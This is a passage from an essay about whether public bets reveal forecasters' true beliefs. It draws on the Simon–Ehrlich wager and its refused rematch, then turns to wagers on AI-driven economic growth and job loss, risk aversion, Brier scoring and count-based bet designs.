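The 61.6 percent figure is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it looks. The periods overlap, with 1900 to 1910 and 1901 to 1911 sharing nine years, so 109 years of prices contain only about ten separate decades. Six wins out of ten could easily happen by chance. In an earlier study of the ten decades of the 20th century, which Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon would have won five by large margins, along with a bet on the century as a whole. The average return is also sensitive to the last few years. It was 10.5 percent in the 2009 draft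 by Kiel and colleagues, which stopped at 2007.

The study shows that one decade of metal prices was a poor test of scarcity, not that Ehrlich was right about it. If real prices were 60 percent likely to fall over a decade under Simon's view and 40 percent likely under Ehrlich's, Simon's win should have raised a neutral observer's confidence in his view from 50 to 60 percent. Anyone who treats a win for Moll in 2034 as proof that AI is an ordinary technology will make the same mistake as the people who thought Simon's win had settled the question of scarcity.

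In Simon's bet, unlike the AI bets, the payment grew with the size of the price change. Simon would have owed $2,000 if the basket had tripled in price. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the wager as a short sale, in which an investor sells something they don't own and gains as its price falls. A growth bet could work the same way, with a payment for every percentage point above 5. Growth of 14 percent would then cost Moll nearly as much as 15 percent, instead of nothing.

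### The rematch that Simon refused

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, and he turned them all down. The two predicted, for example, that there would be less fertile cropland and less firewood per person, a smaller catch of ocean fish per person, more deaths from AIDS and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity. Simon objected that these weren't measures of human welfare. He said it was as if he had predicted how athletes would perform at the next Olympics and they had offered to bet on the condition of the track.

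*Truth Serum*, a post in Caplan's newsletter Bet On It, describes how Desroches, Geloso and Szurmak checked the outcomes in 2021. On the original terms, which ran to 2004, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With more recent data the score was nine to three. But Simon had named the measures he would have preferred, such as life expectancy, food supply and fish consumption including farmed fish, and he would have won on all of them except skin cancer. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018.

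Conditions in the world were the same for both sets of bets, so the choice of measure decided the winner. Caplan concludes that anyone can propose terms too lopsided for a sensible opponent to accept, and that a bet is informative only if both sides agree in advance that the measure counts. That is a good reason to value the August 2026 bet, whose two sides worked out the terms together. It is also a reason not to count deBoer's seventeen conditions as a test that Alexander failed, since Alexander never agreed to them.

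Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?* quotes a defence of Ehrlich that calls bets "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future". The defence also presents Simon's refusal of a bet as a sign that he wouldn't back up his own rhetoric. It is hard to hold both views, because refusing a bet can't be very revealing if bets are a poor test.

### A timid offer

People who expect very fast AI progress face the same accusation when they offer cautious bets. The Effective Altruism Forum blogger who gave about 60 percent odds to the kind of growth described in AI 2027 defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. A reader asked if he would bet money on any prediction about the years before 2028. He said he was less sure about bets that early, but would bet that the United States would have at least one year of 10 percent growth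 in the next 15 years.

Another reader found this absurdly weak. AI 2027 describes hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2027, and the blogger himself had mentioned a 95-trillion-fold increase in AI research capacity over a decade. The reader concluded that the blogger was wildly risk averse, didn't believe what he was writing, or had left out caveats about dates. The blogger replied that the 95 trillion figure only illustrated exponential growth, that one AI 2027 author had a median date closer to 2031, and that he put the chance of 10 percent growth by 2029 below 50 percent.

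The critic was right that "the kind of growth" in AI 2027 sounds like a forecast for the 2020s, and that the offer showed it wasn't one. But the offer doesn't show that the blogger was insincere. If he meant even odds, he needed a 50 percent chance of winning to break even, so someone who put the chance at 60 percent would expect to gain. The offer is also nearly the opposite of Moll and Imas's view. It makes a much weaker claim than AI 2027 does, though still quite a strong one by the standards of mainstream economics. Its main defect was that a rebound from a recession could satisfy it, as another reader pointed out, and the blogger was open to fixing this by measuring growth from the previous peak.

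### Why sincere people refuse

Risk aversion can justify a small stake even when someone is confident of an advantage. Suppose a person with $50,000 in savings gives the fast-growth side of the August bet a 25 percent chance. At odds of 4 to 1, a stake of $10,000 has an expected gain of $2,500. But if every doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them, the expected change in their welfare is

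0.25 × ln(90/50) + 0.75 × ln(40/50) ≈ −0.02,

which is negative, so they should refuse. The best stake for them is a fraction 0.25 − 0.75/4 of their savings, or about $3,100.

Thomas Kwa, who had criticised the odds in Manheim's bet, put the chance that world energy use would jump by a quarter in a single year before 2035 at more than 25 percent. Grilo immediately offered to bet $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, odds at which Kwa would break even if the probability were exactly 25 percent. Kwa thought the bet was in his favour but did not take it. He expected financial markets to offer better odds on something so unlikely, and said a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion. He would consider a smaller bet at even odds on a jump before 2045.

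Others dislike betting. The economist Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib in December 2024 that winning $50 from a friend or chasing a stranger for payment wasn't worth the aggravation to him. Before that year's US election, he had publicly given Donald Trump a 75 percent chance of winning, when betting markets gave 60 to 65 percent, but he didn't bet. His savings also belonged to his wife, who would have disliked him losing thousands of dollars on politics. There is little reason to doubt that his forecast was sincere, since he published it in advance and it was more confident than the market odds.

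A famous person's refusal to bet is even less informative. *Some points on betting*, a contribution to a 2013 debate among economics bloggers, observes that someone as widely read as Tyler Cowen must receive an exhausting number of challenges to bet. Amodei and Clark, too, could hardly answer everyone who wanted to bet against them.

Someone who forecasts that AI will replace many jobs can consistently refuse a bet with an early date, because adoption may be slow at first. A reader of Astral Codex Ten turned a forecast that AI would replace half of all jobs in ten years into 5 percent a year, and proposed a bet at 3 to 1 on a 5 percent fall in knowledge work by the end of 2027. The reader then acknowledged that a trickle of early adopters would probably come first, and suggested a 10 percent fall by 2030 instead. If the number of replaced jobs doubled every two years and reached half of all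 jobs in the tenth year, about 3 percent would be gone after two years.

Payment in dollars also makes the bets harder to interpret, since even Caplan accepted that $2,000 would be "a trivial sum" by 2043 if Barnett was right. A bettor who refused the same odds in plain dollars might have done so because the winnings would be worth too little, rather than because they doubted the forecast.

Pride also affects which odds people accept. A reader of Caplan argued that prestige nearly always outweighs the money in public bets. Someone who believes an event has a 20 percent chance might turn down odds slightly better than 4 to 1, because the small expected profit wouldn't make up for probably having to concede in public. Ehrlich had already lost once and might have paid $10,000 for a 10 percent chance of beating Simon. This is a strong argument against inferring people's confidence from the odds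 they accept, though it applies less to Ho, whose possible loss of $200,000 would matter to most people.

Refusing a public bet is weaker evidence about a forecaster's sincerity than accepting one. Suppose 80 percent of sincere forecasters would refuse, and 95 percent of bluffers would. If an observer starts with a 70 percent chance that a forecaster is sincere, Bayes' rule lowers it to 66 percent after a refusal and raises it to 90 percent after an acceptance. Caplan goes too far when he claims in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021) that people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about.

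### A tax on bullshit

Alex Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief, because a bet costs a bullshitter more than an honest person. He was defending the forecaster Nate Silver, who had offered a critic a bet on that year's US presidential election. An editor at the New York Times thought the offer made Silver look partisan. Tabarrok added that Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds his own model implied, and that a coin toss could decide which.

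None of the main AI bets uses the coin toss, which would reveal more about what the bettors believe. MacAskill's side chose to bet on fast growth, so the odds give readers only a lower limit on the probability they assigned to it. If Albanie had to name a probability and then accept either side at the matching odds, overstating or understating it could leave him with a bet he expected to lose. Someone who claimed a 60 percent chance of a year of 10 percent growth would have to be willing to stake $60 to win $40 by betting for it, or $40 to win $60 by betting against it.

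The economics blogger Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, points out that a bet can offset other risks, so a person may take it without believing it will win. Manheim's bet is partly a hedge of this kind. Smith and Cowen would instead infer people's beliefs from their whole portfolios. Caplan replies in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* (Bet On It) that Smith and Cowen should then be able to tell what a random person believes from that person's investments. His objection is convincing here, because someone who expects explosive growth could hold the same index fund as Moll.

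Cowen also worries, in a passage quoted on Econlib, that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan accepts that it might discourage thinking out loud, but only for people who won't back down when offered constructive criticism. Most writing about AI and the economy is exploratory, and requiring people to bet whenever they speculate would do more harm than good. A duty to bet seems better suited to confident forecasts with dates, such as mass unemployment within five years.

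One of deBoer's readers complained that betting "devolves into endless lawyering over definitions", and there are plenty of examples in the AI bets, from the llama without a clear bell to the meaning of "occupational category". This lawyering is often the most useful part of betting if it happens before the bet is made. Moll and MacAskill dealt with recession rebounds and AI systems in the population within two days, and a reader of Sumner noted that friends who try to write down a bet often discover that they don't disagree. Once the bet has been made, the same argument is about money and pride, and observers learn little from it.

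Even a well-drafted bet can leave the original dispute untested. Caplan is pleased that Ehrlich's 15 offers contained none of his usual hyperbole, and he credits the discipline of betting. But people had argued about Ehrlich's predictions of mass starvation, which a bet on firewood couldn't test. When the prospect of losing makes a forecaster retreat to a safe claim, the public should notice which claim the forecaster dropped.

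Tabarrok's remark that a bet is a tax on bullshit applies least to the August 2026 bet, because he judged both sides sincere when he welcomed it on Marginal Revolution. If he was right, there was no bluffing to penalize. The bet is still valuable because it makes a vague dispute precise.

### One bet or many forecasts

A single bet is a weak test of judgement for the same reason that one decade was a weak test of scarcity. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to each of 50 unrelated events and another gives 5 percent. If the first event doesn't happen, the result favours the second forecaster by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. If three of the 50 happen, the evidence favours the second forecaster by

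(0.05/0.20)³ × (0.95/0.80)⁴⁷ ≈ 50 to 1.

Caplan agrees that isolated bets don't prove anything and relies on his record instead, which he expected to reach 22 wins out of 22 in January 2021. Readers replied that he mostly bets on the status quo, often at even odds. Someone who always bet against events with a 5 percent chance would win 22 in a row about a third of the time. Knowing that dramatic change is rare is a skill many pundits lack. But a record of winning bets on the status quo is poor evidence about rare dramatic changes, and the question is whether AI will bring one.

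One reader suggested that Caplan publish 50 or 100 predictions a year with probabilities and score them, as Alexander has done. A common method is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 20 percent to something that doesn't happen scores 0.04, and one who gives 5 percent scores 0.0025. Over many forecasts, people score best by reporting what they believe, and they can't improve their expected score by choosing a convenient opponent.

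Forecasters can still choose easy questions. Anyone can get an excellent score by predicting that the sun will rise, so scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, as they do on the forecasting panels. Betting avoids this problem because no one will bet against a sunrise. It also gives the bettors a reason to check the outcome years later.

Transformative AI would arrive only once, so neither method can test predictions about its arrival repeatedly. Fifty forecasts about the US economy in 2029 aren't independent tests, because one recession could make half of them wrong. Scores on short-term questions are also better evidence of how well a person understands the next year than of whether their theory of the 2040s is right.

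A bet on a count would have some of the advantages of both. Two people could take the 50 largest office occupations and bet on how many will lose a tenth of their share of US employment by 2030. One would pay the other $100 for each occupation above five, and receive $100 for each one below. A fall in a single occupation would then change the payment by $100 instead of deciding the whole bet. Related occupations would probably decline together, so the result would contain less information than 50 independent bets, but it would distinguish between AI having replaced a few kinds of office work and AI having replaced most of them.
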